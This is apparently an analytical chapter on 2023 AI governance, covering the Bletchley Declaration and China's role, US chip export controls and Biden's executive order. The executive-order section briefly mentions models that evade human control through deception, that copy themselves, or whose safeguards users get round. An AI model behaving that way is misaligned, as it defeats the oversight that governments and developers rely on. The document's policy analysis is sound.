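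One possible reason for Beijing to accept was concern about the technology itself. On 26 October Andrew Yao, one of China's best-known computer scientists, and other Chinese academics joined Western colleagues in a paper that called for tighter regulation of advanced AI. Chinese authorities don't usually welcome public demands, so Drexel suspected that the academics had cleared the paper with officials first. He also suggested that talks on safety might give China time to work on its own AI. And if Chinese leaders came to believe that the chip controls made it impossible to keep pace, they might favour strict international rules to slow the Americans down.

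China also wanted to be recognised as a maker of rules. On 18 October, the day after the new chip controls, Xi Jinping launched a Global AI Governance Initiative, in which he called for collaboration between countries and opposed "unilateral coercive measures", Chatham House wrote. The British summit two weeks later, which the United States attended, was a good place to press the same points. The hosts listed Xi's initiative among international efforts in their official account of the meeting.

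Wu's reported remarks best fit a wish for standing, because he spoke mostly about who should have a voice and who may use the technology. But a government can want standing and also worry about losing control of AI, and the speech doesn't show how much each motive mattered. Still, Beijing evidently valued a place at the summit, since it sent its delegation two weeks after new American restrictions gave it a ready excuse to stay away.

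### What the signatories of the declaration promised

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, begins with the benefits of AI and then turns to familiar problems such as bias, privacy and deceptive content. Next, it describes two sources of danger from frontier AI. People may misuse a model intentionally, or the model may cause "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which means that it pursues something its makers did not want. The signatories were "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about AI making disinformation worse. Their gravest warning is of the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

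Sunak called the Bletchley Declaration the first international statement about the nature of the risks. Every government that signed it made a real concession to the shared-threat framing by accepting that a model might do catastrophic harm without any enemy intending it.

The promises are much weaker than the diagnosis. The governments set themselves an agenda with two items:

- to identify "AI safety risks of shared concern" and build a common scientific understanding of them;
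- to build "respective risk-based policies across our countries", while recognising that approaches may differ with national circumstances and law.

In the Bletchley Declaration's second agenda item, "respective" means that each government makes its own policy. The signatories say these policies should include safety tests, research, public-sector expertise and more transparency from companies, but they set no standard for any of them. They place a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety on the developers of the most powerful systems, but only "encourage" them to be open about their plans. The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" occur five times in the declaration. The signatories also resolved to support an international network of research on frontier safety and to meet again in 2024.

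Truss's prediction that China would not abide by the agreement was never really tested, because the agreement required so little that it would be quite hard for any government to break.

The declaration's omissions are as informative as its promises. The word "extinction", which Sunak had quoted six days earlier, does not appear. The signatories created no inspectors and set no level of danger at which a developer must stop. They did not mention chips or export controls, although Wu had alluded to them that day. Nor did they mention military AI, where the United States and China have most reason to fear each other. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), participants noted the military use of AI as a further risk, but it "was not the main subject of discussion on either day".

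Participants raised bolder ideas in the sessions. Several thought that the companies' voluntary commitments would eventually need a basis in law. Others suggested that governments might presume a model dangerous until its developer had proved it safe, or test models early in training. Someone proposed an "infallible off-switch" for AI in critical infrastructure. The participants left all of these ideas for the next summits, in South Korea and France.

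A failure of nerve can only partly explain the declaration's vagueness. The British government had less than five months between announcing the summit and holding it, and it needed the signatures of countries that agreed on little else. If the text had covered military AI or chips, either the United States or China, and perhaps both, would very likely have refused to sign.

### Testing without China

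On the second day a smaller group agreed to work together on testing new models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants as the European Union and ten countries: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It also lists ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the French firm Mistral AI. Neither China nor any Chinese company was on the list.

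The participants agreed that someone outside the company should test frontier models both before and after release, above all for dangers to national security, public safety and society. Each government would ensure that models developed in its own country were tested. Governments would plan to share results, where safe, with other countries where a model was due for release. They would also exchange staff and work towards common methods and standards. The companies agreed to support independent tests of their next models. Information Age's *Bletchley Park AI summit takeaways* noted that none of these commitments was legally binding.

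This agreement was no more legally binding than the declaration, but it was more useful to the governments that joined it. Governments that exchange staff and methods learn how to find dangerous abilities in a model, and perhaps also how to bring them out. The British testers also worked closely with intelligence officials. After recent reports of an alleged Chinese spy in Parliament, the British government was unlikely to share that work with Beijing.

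It is unclear whether Britain kept China out of the testing agreement or China declined to join. Reuters wrote that China did not back the agreement, and the Chinese ministry would not say why. Eighteen of the countries that had signed the declaration were missing from the testing list, including India, Brazil and Israel, so China's absence alone doesn't show that Britain excluded it. But unlike most of those countries, China had companies trying to build frontier models. The wording also suggests exclusion, since the governments spoke of collaborating with others that had "aligned interests and relevant capabilities", and Sunak presented the result as an agreement between companies and "like-minded governments".

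### The scientific report

China had a place in the scientific follow-up. In his October speech, Sunak had proposed a "truly global expert panel", inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science for governments. The experts would come from the countries and organisations at the summit, including China, and would publish a report on the state of AI science.

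At Bletchley, all the countries present supported a version of this. The British technology department commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a signatory of the extinction-risk statement and an adviser to the taskforce, to chair a group of academics who would write the report. An advisory panel with representatives of the participating countries would guide them, and Sunak said every country had promised to nominate experts. The report later appeared as the *International AI Safety Report*.

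The plan was more British than the climate panel that had inspired it. A single government commissioned the report, and the secretariat was to be in the UK, Gill noted in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* for the Institute for Government, a British think tank. But China could send an expert on the same terms as the United States. Countries could also work on the report together safely, since the writers were to assess what scientists knew about the capabilities and risks of AI, which did not require anyone to hand over a model or a secret test.

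### The four questions at Bletchley

The Bletchley Declaration describes a danger to people everywhere that comes from the models themselves, through misuse or loss of control. It treats no state as an adversary. Its remedy is shared science and separate national policies, which is a mild form of risk logic. All countries, including rivals, may take part. The declaration fits the shared-threat framing on all four counts and, unusually for that framing, China signed it.

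In the testing agreement the first three answers hardly change, though national security comes first in its list of risks. The danger still comes from the models and the remedy is still precaution. Only the answer about partners differs, since they are now allies and friendly states, with their companies. This looks more like partners who trust one another managing a shared threat than like disguised rivalry, because nobody in the agreement spoke of getting ahead of China or keeping technology from it. The arrangement has a weakness by the British government's own reasoning, because Cleverly and Camrose had both said that leaving China out would make Britain less safe.

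### Breakthrough or symbol

Cuéllar (2023) wrote in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* that British officials had "engineered a major diplomatic breakthrough", but granted that they had not come close to solving every problem. Sunak said that some people had told him not to invite China and others that he would never get an agreement with it, and that "both were wrong". Gill, who was less enthusiastic, thought the summit had achieved its aims, "albeit narrow ones", and that two weeks earlier its results would have seemed the upper end of what was plausible. He also suspected that British influence over AI had already peaked, since most of the leading companies were American and China had more economic power.

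Drexel told Henshall that anyone who believed the United States and China were "coming together on AI from this summit" was missing the larger picture, because Washington had declared "something close to economic war on China" through its chip controls. American diplomats had complained to him that whenever they tried to treat shared problems such as climate change or space debris separately, China subordinated them to its wider contest with the United States.

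Robert Trager, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, replied by citing the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which Washington and Moscow agreed to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons despite their poor relations. The comparison shows that rivals can cooperate on a narrow interest. But the treaty required most countries to forgo nuclear weapons and accept inspections, whereas the signatories of the Bletchley declaration gave up nothing.

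Sunak had made fairly modest claims for the invitation beforehand. He wanted a shared statement and an expert panel, and he got both with China included. By that measure he was right and his critics were wrong. Besides a seat at the summit and a signature on the statement, China got the right to nominate an expert and the expectation of further summits. The invitation did not extend to tests, methods or models. It caused a quarrel in the governing party and, if Nikkei's sources were right, drew an objection from Tokyo, but Britain gave up no technology or security arrangement with its allies. Sunak's willingness to take on his own party shows that he meant what he said about engaging China, but it is little evidence of what he would have done if engagement had required greater sacrifices.

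Some later evidence suggests that the meeting mattered in Beijing. A year after the summit, the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, reported that China's leaders had repeatedly praised Bletchley's role in international AI governance. It also found growing concern about catastrophic risks among Chinese AI experts, and noted that Premier Li Qiang and Foreign Minister Wang Yi had called for measures to prevent a loss of human control. The summit may have encouraged this concern, but it can't have started it, because Yao and his colleagues had published their warning before the delegates arrived.

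## American chip export controls of 2022 and 2023

In October 2022, almost six months before the British government published its white paper, the United States made it very hard for anyone in China to buy the chips used to train advanced AI. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had argued in March 2021 that the United States was badly prepared for a contest with China over AI, and the chip rules turned that thinking into law.

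### The commission's warning

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence through the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2019, according to The War Zone's *U.S. 'Not Prepared To Defend Or Compete' With China On AI* (2021). Eric Schmidt chaired it, with Robert Work as his deputy, and its fifteen members came from technology, business, universities and national security. The commission's *Letter from the Executive Director* describes the mission from Congress as maintaining "the United States' advantage in artificial intelligence". Congress had therefore already treated AI as a contest between states when it asked the members how to stay ahead.

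The final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence ran to 756 pages. "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era," Schmidt and Work wrote in its *Chair and Vice Chair Letter*. They cited Henry Kissinger's remark that leaders have the most room to act when they know the least, and added that America's room was shrinking. They were arguing for action before the evidence was complete, much as people who feared losing control of AI did in 2023.

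The idea carried over from the Trump administration to Biden's. Congress had set up the commission under Trump, and Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, spoke at its summit in July 2021. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2021), he warned of competitors who used their dominance of critical technology supply chains to coerce others. "These are the stakes of systemic rivalry," he said, borrowing a European phrase.

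### What the 2022 rules covered

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that licenses sensitive exports, released the rules on 7 October 2022. They covered finished chips, chipmaking machines, and Americans who help Chinese factories use those machines.

A chip fell under the rules only if it passed two thresholds at once, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) sets out:

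- **Processing performance.** Take the number of operations the chip can perform per second, in trillions, and multiply it by the number of bits in each operation. The result had to be 4,800 or more. The multiplication by bits is there because a chip can usually do more operations when the numbers are shorter.
- **Interconnect speed.** The chip had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

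The second threshold mattered because developers train a large model on thousands of chips, which constantly pass results to one another. A fast chip with slow connections is less useful in such a cluster.

The chipmaking controls applied to China's more advanced factories. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) lists three kinds of product: logic chips, which do calculations, with three-dimensional transistors and features of a nominal 16 or 14 nanometres or smaller; working-memory chips (DRAM) of 18 nanometres or less; and storage chips (NAND flash) with at least 128 layers. Selling American equipment to a Chinese factory that made any of these chips required a licence, as did support for the factory's work by American citizens and companies.

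The bureau also restricted sales for Chinese supercomputers. It defined a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100 quadrillion high-precision calculations per second within 41,600 cubic feet, or roughly 1,180 cubic metres.

### How a licence rule works

The controls required licences rather than banning all sales. Sellers had to check the product and its destination against the Commerce Control List and, if the list required a licence, apply to the bureau. For most of the new items, officials would start from a "presumption of denial", meaning they expected to refuse unless the applicant gave them a good reason not to. They would judge applications case by case when chipmaking equipment was going to a plant in China whose owner had its headquarters in the United States or certain friendly countries. The bureau expected its new chip rules to bring in about 1,600 additional applications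 a year.

The rules also covered goods that never passed through the United States. A chip made abroad could need an American licence if its maker had relied directly on certain American software or technology, or if the main equipment in the factory was a product of such technology. This applied only if the seller knew that the chip was going to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained that many supercomputer parts based on American technology come from other countries, so ordinary controls would not stop them. The rules let Washington restrict sales by manufacturers in allied countries as well as its own.

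The bureau put the equipment rules into effect on the day it released them, the rules on American personnel five days later, and the rules on chips on 21 October. It did not seek public comment on the equipment controls before they took effect, citing "the urgent need for this rule to counter China's actions". It later said that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile parts and machines.

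A named adversary, little time and a shortened procedure are all signs of threat logic, but the procedure was less unusual than it looks. The bureau had issued most of its earlier rules without first publishing a proposal, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allowed it to do so.

### How the 2023 revision closed the gap

A company could avoid the 2022 rules by slowing a chip's connections without reducing its processing speed. After reviewing the rules' first year, the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that some uncontrolled chips "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability". On 17 October 2023 it therefore dropped the connection-speed threshold. In one passage of *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the bureau tells a commenter that it is keeping the threshold, but the legal definition later in the same document omits it.

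The new definition uses two quantities:

- Total processing performance = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bits per step
- Performance density = total processing performance ÷ chip area in square millimetres

The factor of 2 follows an industry convention that counts one multiplication and one addition as two operations. The area includes only the parts of the chip with the newer, three-dimensional transistors.

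A chip now needed a licence if its total processing performance was at least 4,800, or if its performance was at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. For a band of somewhat weaker chips, the seller could instead notify the bureau, which had 25 days to allow the sale or require a licence.

Suppose a company designs a data-centre chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Under the 2022 rules its performance is 300 × 16 = 4,800, which meets the threshold. The chip needs a licence for China if its connections run at 600 gigabytes per second, but not if the company slows them to 500. The 2023 rules count the same operations as 150 trillion multiply-and-add steps and double that number, so the total is still 2 × 150 × 16 = 4,800, but the chip now needs a licence regardless of its connection speed.

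The density threshold was meant to stop a second way round the rules, which was to buy more, smaller chips. Three chips that each perform 100 trillion operations per second at 16 bits match the first chip's processing performance, but each one scores only 1,600. Under the 2022 rules none of them needed a licence. Under the 2023 rules the answer depends on their size:

| Imaginary data-centre chip | Calculation | October 2022 | October 2023 |
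|---|---|---|---|
| 300 trillion operations, 600 GB/s connections | 300 × 16 = 4,800 | Licence | Licence |
| 300 trillion operations, 500 GB/s connections | 300 × 16 = 4,800 | Free | Licence |
| 100 trillion operations, 250 mm² | 1,600 ÷ 250 = 6.4 | Free | Licence |
| 100 trillion operations, 400 mm² | 1,600 ÷ 400 = 4.0 | Free | Notification |
| 100 trillion operations, 600 mm² | 1,600 ÷ 600 = 2.7 | Free | Free |

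A chip designer can still avoid the control by spreading the same performance over a larger piece of silicon, but this has become expensive because it takes more than twice as much advanced silicon for each unit of computing.

The bureau also tried to stop Chinese companies from buying through other countries, after reports that some had bought chips through foreign subsidiaries or used data centres abroad. It required a licence to sell controlled chips anywhere to a company with its headquarters or parent company in China. It also extended the licence requirement to many more destinations, although it would normally approve sales to those not under an American arms embargo. It left open how to treat the renting of computing power over the internet and asked for comments.

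### Military grounds and the wish for a lead

The official reasons were mostly military. The bureau wrote in 2022 that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, to speed up military decisions and to improve radar, jamming and signals interception. It also cited the surveillance of Chinese citizens, which it treated as a human rights abuse. Alan Estevez, who ran the bureau, said he wanted to keep "sensitive technologies with military applications" from China's military, intelligence and security services.

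Sullivan had given a broader reason three weeks earlier. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), a speech to the Special Competitive Studies Project, he repeated that new technologies should "work for, not against, our democracies and security". He rejected an older "sliding scale approach", under which the United States had tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. He argued that conditions had changed and that the country now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible". *Schrödinger’s Cat Emerges from the Bag*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that besides restrictions, the speech covered investment in American science and the training of talent.

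Selling a chip to a Chinese hospital does no harm if the aim is to weaken the Chinese military and the chip stays there, but it does matter if the aim is the largest possible lead, because the chip adds to China's computing power. Sullivan's argument is about relative gains, meaning what a state gains compared with a rival.

The bureau did not separate the two reasons. Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022) records that, at a briefing on 13 October 2022, the bureau linked the controls to Sullivan's phrase about the lead. Covington, another law firm, described the rules as a new approach to "technology containment" in *U.S. Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022). A year later, when a commenter quoted Sullivan, the bureau answered that the controls were consistent with his policy but insisted that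 they "were not implemented as protective trade measures".

The bureau used China's policy of "military-civil fusion", under which the government removes barriers between civilian research and the armed forces, to justify a rule covering the whole country on military grounds. If officials cannot tell which civilian buyer will pass a chip to the army, they have a military reason to restrict every buyer. The bureau could therefore defend the rule without mentioning a general lead in technology. The argument is reasonable up to a point, but it makes the military justification almost impossible to refute, because any advanced civilian technology might reach an army.

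The controls best fit an attempt to hold a large lead in the computing power behind advanced AI and supercomputers, which officials wanted chiefly for its military value. The exemptions are better evidence of this aim than the speeches. In 2023 the bureau left most consumer chips alone and said that it had not meant to affect the production of older kinds of chip in China, which it would hardly have done if the government had wanted to hold back the whole Chinese economy. But the controls also included a presumption of denial for the whole country, which would not have been needed if the only concern had been known military buyers.

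### Frontier AI, as Washington saw it

The 2022 rules came out the month before ChatGPT, and the bureau had restricted individual companies' sales of AI chips earlier that year. Washington had therefore written the rivalry framing into law half a year before the British government announced its taskforce. The 2023 revision appeared fifteen days before the Bletchley summit and took effect about two weeks after it, so American officials signed a declaration with China while companies were preparing to comply with tighter controls on chip exports to it.

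In its October 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security used London's vocabulary, writing that "advanced or frontier AI capabilities" were a particular concern because they could help people design weapons of mass destruction. Sunak gave a similar warning that month, but he was worried about terrorists, criminals and AI systems that nobody controlled, while the bureau was worried about the Chinese armed forces. The dangers it listed included automatic target recognition, unmanned combat systems and cyberattacks.

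On the four questions, the controls fit the rivalry framing almost entirely. They treat the Chinese state as a threat to the security of the United States and its allies, including their military superiority. The remedy is to deny China chips, machines and expertise. Allies may take part, and the Commerce Department said it had consulted them beforehand.

The controls also required a sacrifice, unlike the British taskforce or the Bletchley Declaration. American companies had to give up sales in a large market, and some objected. A government that accepts this probably believes what it says about the danger, or at least thinks the lead is worth the lost sales.

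### Was there a race?

The bureau received 43 comments on the 2022 rules and answered them in the 2023 document. It paraphrased the critics, so their original comments may have been more forceful.

One commenter argued that China's military relies mainly on older, simpler chips that Chinese factories can make themselves, and that American controls would have little effect on these. The bureau conceded that some Chinese weapons might not need the most advanced chips, but replied that hypersonic missiles and the supercomputers that help to design weapons do. This is a good defence of the supercomputer rules but a weaker one of the controls on chips for training AI, because much of the bureau's case for those controls rested on what frontier models had the "potential" to do in war.

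There are other reasons to think officials overstated the race. The commission that gave the best-known warning had a mandate to preserve an American advantage, and people with that task are unlikely to report that no one is catching up. The bureau's main evidence of China's intentions in AI was the country's announced goal of leading the world by 2030, and governments often announce goals they don't reach. A country can also want to be good at AI without trying to beat other countries.

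Defenders of the controls can point to evidence from outside the commission. The bureau cited the February 2023 assessment in which American intelligence agencies judged that China was "rapidly expanding and improving" its AI. Intelligence agencies also look for threats, so this is not fully independent support. But Chinese leaders had chosen the 2030 goal themselves, and a government does not have to be sure a rival will succeed to worry about it. There is good evidence that China wanted to lead in AI and use it in its armed forces, but much weaker evidence that the two countries were in a race that one of them could win permanently.

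Policy can also intensify a race. One commenter asked Washington to strengthen ties with China to reduce the risk of war. Another expected China to come under growing pressure to stay at the frontier of AI and to explore every workable way of doing so. The Bureau of Industry and Security told the first commenter that the government cooperated with China in several ways but would act where Chinese policies ran against American interests. It did not discuss whether the controls would convince Chinese leaders that they had to race.

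### Would the controls help Chinese chipmakers?

Chinese companies had less reason to buy from local suppliers while they could buy better American products. One commenter told the bureau that the rules had already given "a significant boost" to Chinese suppliers of materials. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, some of them Chinese, would replace American ones. Others pointed out that American firms spend part of their Chinese revenue on research, so lost sales might eventually reduce the lead that the controls were meant to protect.

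The bureau accepted that Chinese suppliers might try to fill the gap, but said it had targeted "key gateway items" that Chinese companies needed and nobody in China made. The controls on chipmaking machines matter so much because restricting only finished chips would have created a protected market for Chinese chipmakers while leaving them free to buy the equipment to serve it. Restricting both made Chinese chips more attractive but harder to produce. The bureau also said it had kept the controls focused to avoid impairing civilian trade with China. Another commenter expected the CHIPS Act, which provided more than $52 billion for the American semiconductor industry, to help preserve the lead over China, and the bureau agreed that the act was important.

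The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The commenter who doubted the military case thought that China could probably make advanced chips itself, though "at significant cost and on a slower timeline". A supporter of the controls could agree and consider that delay a success. They still disagree about how long the delay would last and what the United States would do with the time. In October 2023, a year after the controls began, nobody could know how long Chinese factories would need to catch up. If they needed many years, the early push towards self-reliance might be an acceptable trade-off, but if they needed only a few, Washington would have given up a market and its influence over Chinese buyers for a brief advantage.

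The bureau issued both sets as interim rules, promised to review the thresholds regularly and asked the public for information about what Chinese factories could make. The figures of 4,800, 1,600 and 5.92 therefore describe the controls of October 2023 and may not apply in late 2026. One amendment in the 2023 rule was due to lapse on 1 January 2026.

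## Biden's executive order and the American delegation at Bletchley

On 30 October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order, an instruction to federal agencies that needs no vote in Congress. It directed the Commerce Department, which had tightened the chip controls on China thirteen days earlier, to find out which dangerous AI models American companies were training and what their safety tests had shown.

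Biden's executive order imposed a legal duty on the developers of frontier AI just as Sunak was promising not to rush into regulation. This counts against the view that London feared AI while Washington feared China.

### What companies had to report

The full text is the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Its term for roughly what the British called frontier AI is "dual-use foundation model". Such a model has at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), works in many contexts, and performs well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples:

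- making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting weaknesses in software automatically;
- "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

A model counted under the order even if its developer had added safeguards, presumably because users sometimes get round them. The order's third example is the danger that British ministers called loss of control, and Biden put it into an American legal text two days before the Bletchley summit opened.

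The Commerce Department had 90 days to start requiring reports from developers. Developers had to describe their current and planned training, who owned the model weights, and how they protected the training and the weights against theft or tampering. They also had to report the results of "red-teaming", in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and explain what they had done about those flaws. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a scientific agency within the department, would write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report results only from tests they had already run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events, and a model's ability to copy itself.

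Nobody can measure a model's abilities before it exists, so the order used the amount of computation used in training as a proxy. The reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' location and capacity. A cluster counted if its machines were in one data centre, exchanged data at more than 100 gigabits per second and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second.

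A cluster at the reporting threshold, running at its full 10²⁰ operations per second, would need 10⁶ seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform the 10²⁶ operations that made a model reportable. In practice clusters run below their theoretical maximum, and at a third of it the same training would take about five weeks. The government would therefore know about most of the places where someone could train a reportable model in a month or two.

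These numbers were provisional, and the Commerce Department was supposed to replace and update them. Computing power is a crude measure of danger because a better training method can produce the same abilities with fewer operations.

The Commerce Department was now counting computing operations both to limit how much computing power a rival could buy, under the chip controls, and to find out how much American companies were using, under the executive order. Exporters needed a licence, which officials expected to refuse, but developers only had to send information and could release a model even after reporting alarming results.

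### A wartime law and a national emergency

Congress had passed no law on frontier AI, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence. According to the order, the reports it required would help "ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for defence and critical infrastructure. The Act lets the government ask manufacturers whether they can supply what the country's defence needs, and the order treated AI as one of those needs.

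The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, argued that Biden had exceeded his authority. It pointed out that earlier presidents had used the act for tangible crises of supply and production, not to regulate a technology. The objection is serious because a test of whether a model can copy itself has little to do with whether the armed forces can buy enough AI. Biden's successor revoked the order before any court had settled the question.

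Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think ordinary politics could have produced the reporting duty, which they compare with routine requirements in the pharmaceutical and aviation industries. The comparison holds for what companies had to do, but the legal basis was unusual because Biden took his authority from a law about national defence.

Another part of the order relied on the national emergency over foreign cyberattacks that President Obama declared in 2015. Biden told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer who used their computers to train a large model with potential for cyberattacks. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to verify their customers' identities. The Bureau of Industry and Security had left the question of rented computing open two weeks earlier, and the reports would show whether a Chinese company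 was training a powerful model on American machines. The passage refers to any "foreign person" and does not single out a country. It falls between the two framings because the hazard is a cyberattack and the suspects are foreigners, but the government asks for information instead of cutting off access.

### The other harms

Safety and security came first among the order's eight principles. The others concerned innovation and competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and American leadership abroad. In the opening paragraph, Biden listed fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation and lost jobs before national security. He promised that his administration would not tolerate AI that disadvantaged people who already lacked equal opportunity, and he wanted labour unions to have a say in how employers used AI.

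Biden also used competitive language, writing that the speed of progress "compels the United States to lead". He wanted to attract foreign talent so that the technologies of the future would be "made in America". But in the principle on leadership he also promised to promote AI safety "with other nations, including our competitors". He was offering to work on safety with China, although he did not name it, in the same month that his government restricted China's access to chips.

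Biden gave officials less help in keeping that promise. The order's section on leadership abroad sets deadlines for working with "international allies and partners" on technical standards and critical infrastructure, and does not mention competitors again.

### What a count of themes can show

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells used thirty labels to measure how Washington's own documents on AI differed. They found much more about regulation in Biden's order than in the report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The most common label they reported for the order was "risk", at 42.24%. "Militarization" made up 1.60% of the labels in the order, 10.67% in the commission's report and 43.7% in a 2020 Congressional Research Service report on AI and national security.

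Readers should be cautious about that last figure, because the percentages partly reflect how the government divided subjects among its documents. The research service has no mandate to look for enemies, and any report about national security will discuss the military. The order's figure is low because Biden left AI in national security systems to a separate memorandum, where much of what might have counted as "militarization" was due to appear.

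It is also unclear which edition of the commission's report they coded. They cite the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Interim Report* (2019) and count 696 references to China. The *Interim Report* has only 96 pages, including the bibliography, so it would need to average more than seven references per page, but China comes up only about half a dozen times in the first nine pages. The commission's *Final Report* (2021) has over 750 pages, so the same count would average slightly less than one per page. They probably coded the final report and cited the interim one by mistake, though only a recount could confirm this.

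They suggested that threat-based texts came mostly from Donald Trump's first term, and a report from November 2019 supports that. The commission had done most of its work under Trump, but the final report came out in March 2021, when Biden was president, so the example fits their argument less well than it seems to.

The study includes no British government texts, so it can't show that London and Washington framed AI differently. A fair test would require applying the same thirty codes to British documents. It might well reveal a similar gap between the white paper on AI regulation and the *Integrated Review Refresh*, published the same month.

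### Harris and Raimondo in England

Vice President Kamala Harris's office announced on 26 October that she would give "a major policy speech" in London on 1 November and attend the summit the next day (Allen, 2023, *Statement by Press Secretary Kirsten Allen*).

Vice President Harris spoke at the American embassy while the summit's first day was under way at Bletchley Park. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023), she said that cyberattacks on an unprecedented scale and bioweapons designed with AI "could endanger the very existence of humanity" and demanded global action. She then asked what else should be called "existential", giving the examples of an elderly man who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with faked explicit photographs, and a young father in prison because facial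 recognition software picked the wrong man. She argued that safety had to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk".

Harris criticized technology companies and did not mention China. She said that when governments fail to regulate them, some companies put profit before their customers, their communities and democracy. She called the companies' voluntary promises a first step and asked Congress to pass legislation.

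Harris also announced the American AI Safety Institute. The White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) placed it inside NIST. Like the British institute, it would test models for dangerous capabilities, but it would also write technical guidance for regulators on discrimination, privacy and the labelling of AI-generated content. At Bletchley Park the same day, the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, described a narrower role for the institute. She told the summit that it would evaluate the risks of "frontier" models and form a partnership with its British counterpart, as Sandle and Holton reported for Reuters.

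Raimondo kept that promise. In the spring of 2024 she and Michelle Donelan signed an agreement between the two institutes. She called it "the culmination of that commitment" in *Remarks by U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo*. That November her department and the State Department brought together safety institutes from nine countries and the European Commission, but not China, in San Francisco. TIME reported her saying there that it "isn't the smart thing to do" to advance AI as fast as possible "just because we can". Her department also enforced the chip controls, so the two policies were not the work of rival groups of officials.

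Harris also made an announcement about military AI, which the Bletchley Declaration left out. In February 2023 the United States had issued principles for using military AI responsibly, including legal review, trained personnel, rigorous testing and compliance with the laws of war. Harris said that 30 countries had joined, while the White House listed 31, including Britain but not China.

### Did London's agenda annoy Washington?

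Reporters described friction between the two governments. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) described "diverging priorities", with Sunak talking about doomsday and the White House about bias, jobs and national security. An anonymous source told its reporters that Harris's office had helped get civil society leaders invited, amid concern that the British guest list favoured industry. BNN Bloomberg (2023) concluded that the United States was reluctant to cede leadership on AI to its ally, and wrote that Harris spoke away from the summit to get more press attention.

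The difference in emphasis was deliberate. A White House official told reporters travelling with Harris that the vice president wanted other countries to address everything from potential catastrophes to harms "already happening" (American Presidency Project, 2023). The timing also took some attention away from Sunak. On 26 October he had announced what he called the world's first AI safety institute, and Washington announced its own six days later. An analyst quoted in GZERO Media's *Did the US steal the UK's AI thunder* credited Downing Street for the event but called Biden's measures the most detailed on AI from any American administration.

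None of this establishes annoyance. These reports quote no American official complaining about the British agenda, and the White House had announced Harris's speech six days in advance. The Institute for Government mentioned the debate over whether Washington had upstaged London, but cited a Financial Times piece that denied any such intention. Joe White, the British technology envoy to the United States, explained that Sunak had chosen extreme risks to avoid duplicating the G7's work. British officials were complimentary in public. When Sunak appeared with Harris a few hours after her speech, he called it "incredibly significant" (*Remarks by Vice President Harris and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak*, 2023), though this proves little because hosts say such things to important guests. The best reading is that the Americans wanted a broader agenda and more of the credit.

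London and Washington disagreed about which harms deserved attention. The Americans challenged Sunak's agenda by raising problems with health insurance and wrongful arrests, and competition with China played no part in the disagreement. Both governments' actions also contrasted with their rhetoric. Sunak left testing voluntary even though he had quoted a warning of extinction, while Biden, who wrote about fraud and bias, required companies to report to the government.

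### The four questions in Washington's safety policy

| | Executive order | Harris's speech | Military declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is in danger? | American security, rights, jobs and privacy | Humanity, and also individuals, communities and democracy | Lawful and safe conduct in war |
| From whom or what? | Misuse, flawed systems, models that escape oversight | AI-enabled attacks, biased systems, careless companies | Irresponsible military use of AI |
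| What remedy? | Reports, tests, guidelines, existing law | Standards, company commitments, new legislation | Legal review, training, testing |
| Who takes part? | Companies, allies and partners; "competitors" in principle | Allies, the United Nations, rich and poor countries, civil society | 31 other states, without China |

All three follow risk logic, and none presents China as the danger. But the order mainly protects Americans, so it is closer to a national safety policy than to the shared-threat framing. Harris's speech fits that framing much better.

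### Restricting China and talking to it

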